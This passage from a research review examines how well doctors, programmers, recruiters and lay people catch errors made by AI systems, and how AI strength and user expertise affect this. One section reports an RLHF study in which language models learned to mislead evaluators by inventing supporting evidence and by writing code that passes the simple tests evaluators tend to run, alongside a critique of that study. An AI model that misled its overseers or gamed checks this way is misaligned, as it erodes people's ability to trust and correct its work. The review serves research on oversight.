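| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
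| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. They made people more likely to follow the AI, but no better at telling when to follow it. Written explanations still gave the best overall result, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way at other error rates, an AI with written explanations would leave them more accurate than no AI as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 39% of photographs. At an error rate of 1%, it would raise their accuracy by about 13 points.

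This calculation weights all mistakes equally, but a missed melanoma is far worse than a false alarm. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, so the AI mainly spared people false alarms. An AI that reduced overall errors but led people to dismiss a few more cancers could do more harm than good.

The physicians had a much harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and about 33% of the time with AI predictions that were right about 79% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

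Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to AI errors. Xu explains the difference between physicians and lay people in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an initial opinion.

This may well be true, but the two groups' results are not directly comparable, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Lay people had only two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time, while a physician guessing among hundreds of diseases would almost never be right. Bad advice also affects the two groups' scores differently. With only two possible answers, anyone who switches to the AI's wrong answer must have been right before, and so loses a point. A physician who already had the wrong disease in mind could switch to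 the AI's wrong suggestion with no effect on the score.

The physicians also had little accuracy to lose. If they were right on their own about 11.5% of the photographs that the AI got wrong, their accuracy on those photographs could have fallen by at most 11.5 points. Lay people with written explanations lost 21.1 points. The physicians saw roughly 380 wrong predictions, and on their own they would have diagnosed only about 44 of those photographs correctly. The result suggests that they mostly kept to the right diagnosis when they had one, but it does not show what they did with the other 336 or so photographs. To find out, one would need to know how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis, including when their own had also been wrong.

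The physicians' caution also led them to rank correct answers too low. The AI was right in about 79 of every 100 cases, and the physicians' first diagnosis was right in about 33. So in at least 46 of every 100 cases, they put another disease ahead of the AI's correct answer. They often seem to have listed the AI's answer lower down, because the right diagnosis was among their top three in about 60 of every 100 cases.

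The medical students did the same task as the physicians, which makes the two groups easier to compare. Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if all their correct answers came in cases where the AI was also correct. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with an uncertainty range from less than 1 point to 13 points. Greater expertise in skin disease was also associated with less deference.

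This is better evidence that expertise helps, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. A student who ignored the AI and wrote down a different wrong disease would also count as deferential, and that could happen often on a task this hard. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. People who know less are less likely to get a case right when the AI gets it wrong, whether or not they trust the AI.

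The order of the diagnoses affected physicians too. People made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's in half of the study's conditions and saw the AI's first in the other half. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first, though final accuracy was about the same. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu describes the increase in deference as a form of automation bias. If physicians are protected mainly by comparing the AI's diagnosis with their own, they may lose some of that protection in workplaces where the AI drafts the diagnosis first.

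### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

Comparing specialists who do the same job avoids some of these problems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

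When the AI's suggestions were correct, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%. Radiologists with moderate experience were much closer to the least experienced, at 24.8%. Experience therefore made a much larger difference when the AI was wrong. An employer who compared these radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would have seen almost no reason to pay for the experienced ones.

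*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment from 2025, found an even sharper difference between inexperienced and experienced readers. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (dangerous bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

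Without AI, the groups had recognised these scans as normal about equally well. Experience made a difference only when the AI gave bad advice. However, each group's figures rest on 30 readings and cover only false alarms. A reader who can dismiss an aneurysm the AI has wrongly marked might still overlook a real one it has missed, because no mark would draw attention to it.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

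A person who sees the right answer does not always act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents (doctors in specialist training) assessed breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model. Wrong estimates did not significantly worsen their ratings of the images, but did significantly worsen their decisions about what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, the residents still chose the action that fitted the AI's wrong estimate. They combined a wrong rating with the right action in only 4.3% of evaluations.

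An experiment that recorded only the ratings would have missed most of this harm. The residents knew enough to read the image, but they seem to have trusted that knowledge less when they had to make a decision about a patient.

*EduPanel*, the study of AI ratings of teaching videos, separated the two steps differently. Its 12 expert raters first scored each video on their own. They then saw the AI's scores, with the instruction "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", and recorded whether they agreed before deciding whether to change their own. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct scores, but they revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Their opinion of the AI's score therefore had little effect on whether they revised their own.

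The experts already had their own scores, so the right response to a wrong AI score was often to leave theirs unchanged. They failed to flag more than half of the planted errors, but the errors rarely misled them. Only about 17% of the revisions that followed a planted error moved towards the wrong score, or about 11 of 312 ratings. If the experts had instead received the AI's scores as a draft to approve, every error they failed to notice would have gone into the final result.

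Replacing every score the experts flagged would not have been a good policy either. If this corrected the flagged scores that were wrong and made the right ones wrong, the break-even formula above implies that it would have reduced the number of errors only if the AI was wrong on more than about 19% of its scores.

### How much expertise raises the catch rate

The mammography experiment gives the clearest estimate. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the least experienced. The effect appeared larger in the aneurysm experiment and smaller in the comparison of students with physicians. If the mammography figures held for other AI systems, replacing a beginner with a very experienced reader would prevent about 51 errors per 1,000 outputs with an AI that errs 20% of the time, and about 10 with one that errs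 4% of the time.

Even so, experts miss many errors. The most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong AI suggestions, and the raters of teaching videos flagged fewer than half of the planted errors. The doctors in Pakistan did somewhat better, but still made mistakes in at least a third of the cases where the AI gave bad advice.

How many errors experts catch also depends on what the errors look like. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department, where an AI system drafted documents for real patients and made its own mistakes. Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the AI had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had spelled out wrongly. They presumably knew what the abbreviations meant, so they probably missed these errors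 because the text looked plausible, and more medical knowledge might not have helped. Similarly, the raters of teaching videos caught 55% of planted scores that were 4 points off but only 29% of those 2 points off. If stronger AI eliminates blatant errors first, experts will catch a smaller share of the rest.

Subtle errors may also do less harm. In the emergency department trial, none of the 117 final records, with or without AI, contained a discrepancy that reviewers judged to have serious consequences. The trial was too small to rule out rare disasters, but it suggests that a low catch rate does not always lead to much harm.

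The other experiments differ from ordinary work in ways that could raise or lower the catch rate. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, while Xu's physicians had only a photograph. But the AI was also wrong often in these experiments, on 17% of the photographs that lay people saw, 30% of the later mammograms, and half of the flawed group's cases in Pakistan. The language models were old by the standards of late 2026. The Pakistani trial used GPT-4o, and Xu and colleagues used the even older GPT-4V to write explanations. None of these experiments tested whether a doctor who has seen hundreds of correct answers in a row would notice the next wrong one.

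## Studies of programmers with different levels of experience

Programmers can test an AI's code by running it, whereas most of the doctors in the experiments above could not try out a diagnosis. Running code immediately exposes many mistakes but seldom a security flaw, because insecure code usually works normally until somebody attacks it. Security is therefore a good place to look for mistakes that take knowledge to notice.

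### Experience and security

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, compared three groups of 53 developers recruited on a freelancing site. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. Everyone built the same small web application, in which users could register, log in, and add or delete links to websites. The instructions told them to pay attention to security. Two researchers checked each program for five common weaknesses and gave it a point for each one it avoided.

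Most of the programs were insecure. The 138 that worked scored an average of 1.81 out of 5 for security without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. One standard deviation of programming experience, about five years, raised the odds of a higher score by 23%. This modest gain would raise an average developer's chance of avoiding each weakness from roughly 41% to 46%, adding about a quarter of a point to their score.

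The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, and Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience. Their estimates make this comparison between Gemini and experience doubtful, because paid Gemini raised the odds by 54% compared with no AI, about as much as ten years of experience would in the same analysis. This estimate was significant by itself, but narrowly missed the threshold after they corrected for comparing several groups.

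AI may still have made a difference despite this null result. Jost and colleagues chose a sample of 159 to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups, but could analyse only the 138 working programs. They observed a smaller difference, and if that is the true difference, a study of this size would miss it about half the time. They had also excluded 30 other developers for breaking the rules on AI use, so the groups may have differed in more than the tool.

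The result is more informative about harm. Before the correction, the plausible range for the odds of writing secure code ran from 12% lower to 93% higher with free Gemini, and from 6% to 125% higher with paid Gemini. So Gemini probably did not make the code much less secure, although an earlier experiment with an older OpenAI model found that AI did.

The study does not show whether experience helps people catch AI mistakes. The analysis estimated one effect of experience for all three groups and did not test whether experience mattered more with AI than without it. Experienced developers may write safer code themselves. Eleven Gemini users said they had used their own knowledge or experience to judge its suggestions, but the researchers saw only the finished programs. Amazon reportedly brought in senior engineers to deal with AI-assisted changes after an outage, and the study therefore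 offers only weak support for measures like this.

The table shows where Gemini helped, giving the share of working programs that had each weakness, with the two Gemini groups combined.

| Weakness | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| Attackers can insert database commands | 21% | 11% |
| Attackers can run code in other users' browsers | 79% | 76% |
| Program accepts input without proper checks | 83% | 84% |
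| Other websites can send requests in a user's name | 96% | 95% |

Gemini users had about half as many problems with passwords and database commands, but almost as many of the other three kinds. Developers seem to have thought little about some of these. Nineteen said they had guarded against inserted database commands, but only four mentioned protection against forged requests from other websites. The AI may have tended to miss the same problems. The developers did not seem to realise how much they had missed, since each group rated the security of its own work above 5 on average on a seven-point scale.

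Developers who reported a background in security did not score higher either. They averaged 1.95 points, compared with 2.20 for those without one, and the difference was not significant. A single course could count as a background, so the result does not show that security knowledge is useless. It does suggest that employers cannot rely on a security background listed on a CV to tell who will write secure code.

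### Specific knowledge and checking habits

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then observed 14 of them coding with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the AI, even though they had just discussed it. Only two noticed a security problem that the task description had not pointed out.

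One of these two had about 18 months of professional experience. She had asked the AI for a feature that lets users update their profiles. Its code read the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. She saw this authorisation flaw immediately. Three of the other people who tried the task had four or five years of experience, and none caught a security problem.

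By contrast, the second engineer, who had three years of experience, asked the AI whether any security concerns remained after it had fixed the bug in his task. It mentioned attacks that overload a service with traffic, which he admitted he had not thought of. He needed only the habit of asking to find this problem, not prior knowledge of it.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that specific security knowledge and deliberate checking matter more than seniority. This is plausible, but two successes are far too few to establish it. Nobody in the study had more than five years of experience, so it provides no evidence about engineers with fifteen. The participants also chose among three tasks, whose flaws may not have been equally easy to spot. The stakes were low too, and one developer was satisfied with code that he said he would not have accepted at work.

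The study is better evidence that people can know about a type of flaw and still not look for it. Several participants described common vulnerabilities in the interview and then accepted code without checking for them. Hiring more knowledgeable people would not fix that by itself. A checklist or an automatic security review might, because neither relies on the developer remembering to check.

### A delete button that passes its tests

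An invented example shows how little time such a check can take and how specific the necessary knowledge is. Suppose someone asks an AI to add a delete button to a note-taking website and receives this Python code:

```python
@app.post("/notes/<int:note_id>/delete")
@login_required
def delete_note(note_id):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM notes WHERE id = ?", (note_id,))
    return "Deleted"
```

The second line blocks anyone who has not logged in. The fourth deletes the note whose number is in the request. The AI also writes two tests. In the first, Alice logs in and deletes her own note, number 41, and the note disappears. In the second, a visitor who has not logged in tries to delete a note, and the site rejects the request. The code passes both tests.

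But the code doesn't check who owns the note. Bob can log in to his own account and delete Alice's note by sending a request to delete note 41. He could delete every note on the site by trying one number after another. To fix this, the database command must also require that the note's owner is the logged-in user, and the program must take that user's identity from the login session.

A non-developer would probably try the delete button on their own note, see that it works and publish the site. A programmer who knows little about security might read the code, notice the login check and be satisfied. Someone who knows this type of flaw would check whose notes a user can delete and see within seconds that the code lets any logged-in user delete anyone's notes.

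People who cannot read code could also find the flaw by creating two accounts and trying to delete one account's note while logged in to the other. But the site might show each user only their own notes, so the tester would have to know how to change the number in the request. Asking an AI whether one user can delete another user's data is easier and might be enough. If nobody checks before the site opens, the flaw may go unnoticed until Alice finds that her notes have been deleted.

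An expert needs to think of the problem only once, because they can then add a third test in which Bob tries to delete Alice's note and the site must refuse. After that, anyone who runs the tests will catch the same mistake in this feature, however many times the AI rewrites the code. The expert's knowledge still matters, but an expert does not have to read every new version.

### What people say they check

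Many people who now make software with AI could not write that third test. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who do "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI and judging the result mainly by running it. They were evenly split among non-developers, novices and professional developers.

All three groups thought AI-generated code was useful for prototypes but often flawed. They differed more in how often they checked it. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it. Non-developers reported checking less often, and they were the only group in which anyone said they never checked.

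When the code failed, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI for another version instead of looking for the fault themselves. The typical non-developer agreed that they sometimes gave up on debugging because they could not understand the code, while the typical novice was neutral and the typical professional disagreed.

Asking the AI again can be sensible, especially if it repairs code better than the user does. But users do this only after they see something go wrong, and Alice's website would show its maker no error message or other reason to ask.

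Fawzy and colleagues also found that the experience group no longer predicted checking or debugging habits once they accounted for how long people had used AI coding tools, how many hours a week they used them and how much they coded without them. People who coded more without AI checked AI-generated code more often and were less likely to respond to an error by just asking the AI again.

Expertise could still matter, because regular coding practice is a large part of what makes someone a professional. The finding suggests that recent practice may be a better guide than a job title to whether people check, which fits Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they do not use. But a single survey cannot show that practice causes people to check, since careful people may both check more and prefer to write some of their own code.

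The answers are also self-reports, and "checking" could mean anything from reading every line to running the program once. On a separate question about testing or reviewing code carefully, the three groups did not differ significantly. Membership in the groups was also somewhat unstable. About a quarter of the participants whose answers the researchers could compare over time had put themselves in a different experience group four weeks earlier.

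### The time experts spend checking

The best-known trial of experienced programmers is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It directly measured how long 16 developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. The developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, each lasting about two hours, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

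The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers spent part of the extra time checking the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code. More than half said they often had to make major changes to it. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

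If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, it takes 119 minutes with it. At the 9% figure, about 11 of those minutes go on reviewing and cleaning up. Without them, the task would still take 108 minutes, so this work cannot explain the whole slowdown. However, the researchers counted testing and debugging separately, so the 9% leaves out some of the work of checking whether the code was good enough.

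The finished code was of similar quality with and without AI, so these developers, who worked on projects with strict standards, seem to have kept quality up by spending more time. AI slowed them down more on tasks they already knew well, where they had less to gain from it. The trial included no novices, so it cannot show whether less experienced people would have spent less time checking or let more mistakes through.

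The slowdown result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the method. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

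Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that, plus eight 2-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the eight tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no benefit.

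Some developers also used several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others did not finish tasks they had to do without AI.

Despite these problems, the raw results suggested a speedup. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a slowdown. But METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the data were those that developers expected AI to help most. Interviews with the participants also suggested this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models materially speed up developers.

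Newer estimates are higher but less reliable. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that, in January 2026, seven of METR's technical staff completed the tasks on which they used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The paper treats this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, partly because saving time on selected tasks does not raise overall productivity by the same factor.

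Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers. It asked how much AI had increased both the speed and the value of their work, since people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures may be unreliable, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and developers in the 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed.

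None of these later figures gives the time spent on checking. If reviewing a task still took 11 minutes while the whole task fell from 119 minutes to 82, reviewing would rise from 9% of the developer's time to 13%. A developer who used the time saved to take on more tasks would complete about 45% more of them, and so would have about 45% more reviewing to do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code reviews took longer after firms adopted AI agents, so something like this may be happening in companies.

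## Experiments with AI of different strength

The experiments with planted errors compared different people who used the same AI. To find out whether checking gets harder as AI improves, researchers need to give similar people the same task, change only the AI, and measure what share of each system's errors they catch. Very few experiments come close to this design. Seven relevant experiments varied the AI, including the comparison of free and paid Gemini. Only one of them reports a catch rate, and it compared two versions of a model that were about equally accurate. The claim that people catch a smaller share of a stronger AI's errors therefore rests mostly on indirect evidence.

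### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* comes closest to a direct test. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each decide which of 44 job applicants to interview for a post that needed mathematical ability. The applications used data on real people who had taken an international skills test, so each one had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI program that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. Everyone practised on 12 applications before the 32 that counted.

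Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3% of the time, compared with about 75.4% for those with the 75% program and about 74.4% for those with the 85% program. The difference between the two programs could easily be due to chance. On a finer scale that also included the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker program had a larger lead, which was borderline statistically significant.

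The effect on effort was clearer. Recruiters with the weaker program spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 20 seconds for those without AI and 19 for those with the stronger program. Recruiters with the weaker program did not open significantly more sections of the applications, so they probably spent the extra time thinking about what they had already seen.

Dell'Acqua does not report catch rates, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Recruiters followed the stronger program's recommendation 73.9% of the time and the weaker program's 53.1% of the time. Each decision was whether to interview someone, so a recruiter who rejected a recommendation was right exactly when the recommendation was wrong. Together, the share of recommendations followed and the share of right decisions therefore determine how many wrong recommendations recruiters caught and how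 many correct ones they overrode.

| | Weaker program | Stronger program |
|---|---|---|
| Program's error rate | 25% | 15% |
| Catch rate | about 95% | about 52% |
| Harmful overrides (share of correct recommendations) | about 31% | about 22% |
| Residual error | about 25% | about 26% |

The 95% is hard to believe, because recruiters without AI got 28% of their decisions wrong, and the inputs are statistical estimates rather than exact counts. But the gap between the catch rates is too wide for modest errors in the inputs to close. This suggests that people catch a smaller share of a stronger AI's errors, but it does not show why. The recruiters with the stronger program may have paid less attention, or its mistakes may have been harder to spot.

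Dell'Acqua concludes that good AI led recruiters to "fall asleep at the wheel", and that firms may sometimes get better results from worse AI. Yet a recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the stronger program would have been right 85% of the time, over 10 points better than the recruiters who used their own judgment. For every 100 applications, those recruiters corrected about 8 wrong recommendations and rejected about 18 correct ones. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect program rejected about 15% of its advice. A firm that owned the stronger program would have gained more by dropping the human check than by buying a worse program.

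Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. The recruiters with high-quality AI actually did about 2 points better, although that difference could also be chance.

Experience mattered most with the weaker program. The next table adds each group's estimated gain from AI to its accuracy without AI.

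| AI | Less experienced recruiters | More experienced recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| 75% accurate | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| 85% accurate | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| Nearly perfect | 86.7% | 84.1% |

More experienced recruiters scored 6 points higher than less experienced ones with the weaker program, 2 points higher with the stronger one, and almost 3 points lower with the nearly perfect one. If this pattern is real, experience becomes less valuable as AI improves, and eventually becomes a disadvantage. But the evidence is thin, because only 49 recruiters across all four groups counted as less experienced, and the recruiters rated their own experience.

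### How much of the improvement reaches users

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do tasks from their own fields, such as evaluating vendor contracts, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals then graded the work out of 7.

On the analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5. Without human help, the weaker models scored about the same and the strongest scored between 5 and 6. But people who used AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, up to one point better than the weaker models alone and up to 1.7 points worse than the strongest. They had good reason to try, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. With the best models, they could probably have earned the bonus by submitting the AI's answer unchanged.

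Merali suggests that people edit AI output towards their own level. Participants may also have asked worse questions than the researchers did, and so never got the better answers. We can't tell these explanations apart from the grades alone. Newer models saved people time, about 8% for each year of progress, so users seem to have gained speed rather than quality. Merali's earlier experiment with translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), also used 13 models and measured speed, quality and earnings, but not errors caught.

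Lay people show a similar pattern. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether written stories about events such as car accidents were true. Each person saw the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector and knew its accuracy, which was either 54% or 89%. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, users of the weaker detector scored 0.57, slightly above the detector's own 0.54, while users of the stronger one scored 0.76, well below its 0.90.

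People followed the stronger detector more than the weaker one, but not nearly enough. They were especially reluctant to accept a confident accusation of lying from either detector. The researchers picked the detectors' errors at random, so the stronger detector's mistakes were no subtler than the weaker one's. Even so, people using the stronger detector did worse than the detector alone.

*ChatBench* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b on test questions. GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points if they used the AI from the start and to 5 if they first answered the question themselves. Forming an opinion first may protect people from bad advice, as it seemed to in the skin disease study, but here it also seems to have reduced the benefit they got from good advice.

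| Users | Improvement in the AI alone | Improvement in people's results with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10 points | −1 point |
| Professionals | about 2 grades out of 7 | about 0 |
| Lay people judging lies | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| People answering test questions | 25 points | 5 or 9 points |

Stronger AI did not clearly make the final results worse in any of these experiments. But people gained at most half of the AI's improvement, and the two groups of professionals gained almost none. This is some evidence against the view that stronger AI needs more expert users, since the recruiters and consultants already knew their fields. It is also some evidence against expecting a better model to reduce errors as much in practice as in tests.

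### More convincing errors and rarer ones

Bowkis and colleagues warned that training on human approval could leave behind the errors people are least likely to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small language models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. In this experiment, software that imitated human judgement gave the rewards.

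Thirty-five paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. They caught 59% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained with rewards and 35% afterwards. When the rewards came from a different source, the catch rate fell from 53% to 30%. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, and the share of wrong programs they caught fell by about 18 percentage points. The researchers counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the change.

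The trained models learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators usually ran, but they were hardly more accurate than before. The experiment therefore shows that errors can become harder to catch without the AI getting stronger, but not that greater strength makes them harder to catch.

The training itself also had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The software that scored the answers did not receive the stories, so a model trained this way could win approval only by sounding right.

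Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories and a newer model. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that it was gaining approval at the expense of accuracy. But they retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The original result is still a warning that a persuasive model can easily mislead people who are short of time, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training produces such a model, at least where the model has enough information to learn the right answer.

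Errors may also become harder to catch simply because they are rarer, just as airport screeners miss unusual threats. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) adds that people who sort the same mix of blood cell images can start to miss the same rare cells, so a second reviewer may help less than expected.

Older research on automation measured catch rates directly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when an automated system was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Together with the recruiters' results, this makes it likely that catch rates fall as AI gets stronger, but nobody seems to have measured how much they fall from one generation of language models to the next.

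A stronger AI can also lead people to use it for the wrong tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people judge from one answer what else a model can do. It found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them, because the models' strengths do not match what people expect. Knowing where an AI tends to fail may therefore help users more than knowing the subject.

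### When the AI is better than the expert

A person checking an AI that is more accurate than they are can easily do more harm than good. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of over 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

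Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The earlier finding has therefore held up so far. As AI improves, adding a person will presumably worsen results on more tasks.

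The results behind these averages varied enormously between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update tested the AI by itself. AI agents also selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, pairs tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, but it suggests that giving an expert a separate job may work better than asking the expert for a second opinion on everything.

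In the best-known medical example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only ordinary references scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Neither fully trained doctors nor residents gained significantly from the AI.

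The doctors may not have seen answers as good as those that scored 92%, because the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 and gave it each case in full, while the doctors typed whatever they thought relevant. Part of the score was also for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a model does consistently and a doctor with ten minutes per case may not. GPT-4's result came from only three attempts at the six cases, so its advantage over doctors without AI could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

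A later trial by many of the same researchers, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had a different result. The 92 doctors in it answered questions about managing patients' care rather than diagnosing them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores were about the same as those of GPT-4 alone. So doctors can benefit from a model that performs at least as well as they do, but this trial found no measurable benefit from adding a doctor to the model.

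*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared novices and experts more directly, on decisions about tutoring students made with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Novices accepted more of the AI's wrong advice, but they were more accurate overall because experts rejected too many of its correct suggestions. An employer who looked only at how often people caught the AI's errors would have chosen the experts and ended up with more mistakes. In most conditions, people with the AI still did worse than the AI alone.

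But people can also improve on the results of an AI that outperforms them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The AI was better than unaided reviewers on every requirement, yet reviewers who used it generally did better than either alone. They caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations. This may be partly because they judged one requirement at a time, which is probably easier than checking a whole diagnosis.

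A person who is weaker than the AI on average can still improve its results if they can tell which of its answers are wrong. Expertise does not guarantee this ability, and experts who overestimate how often they can spot wrong answers will make the results worse. Researchers can test whether a person improves the AI's results by scoring the AI alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases. Without the AI-alone score, an experiment that finds a benefit from using AI cannot show whether the human check helped.

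### When the user leaves something out

A novice can also do worse than the AI without rejecting anything it said. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and others used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

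When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without the models. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in less than 44.2%.

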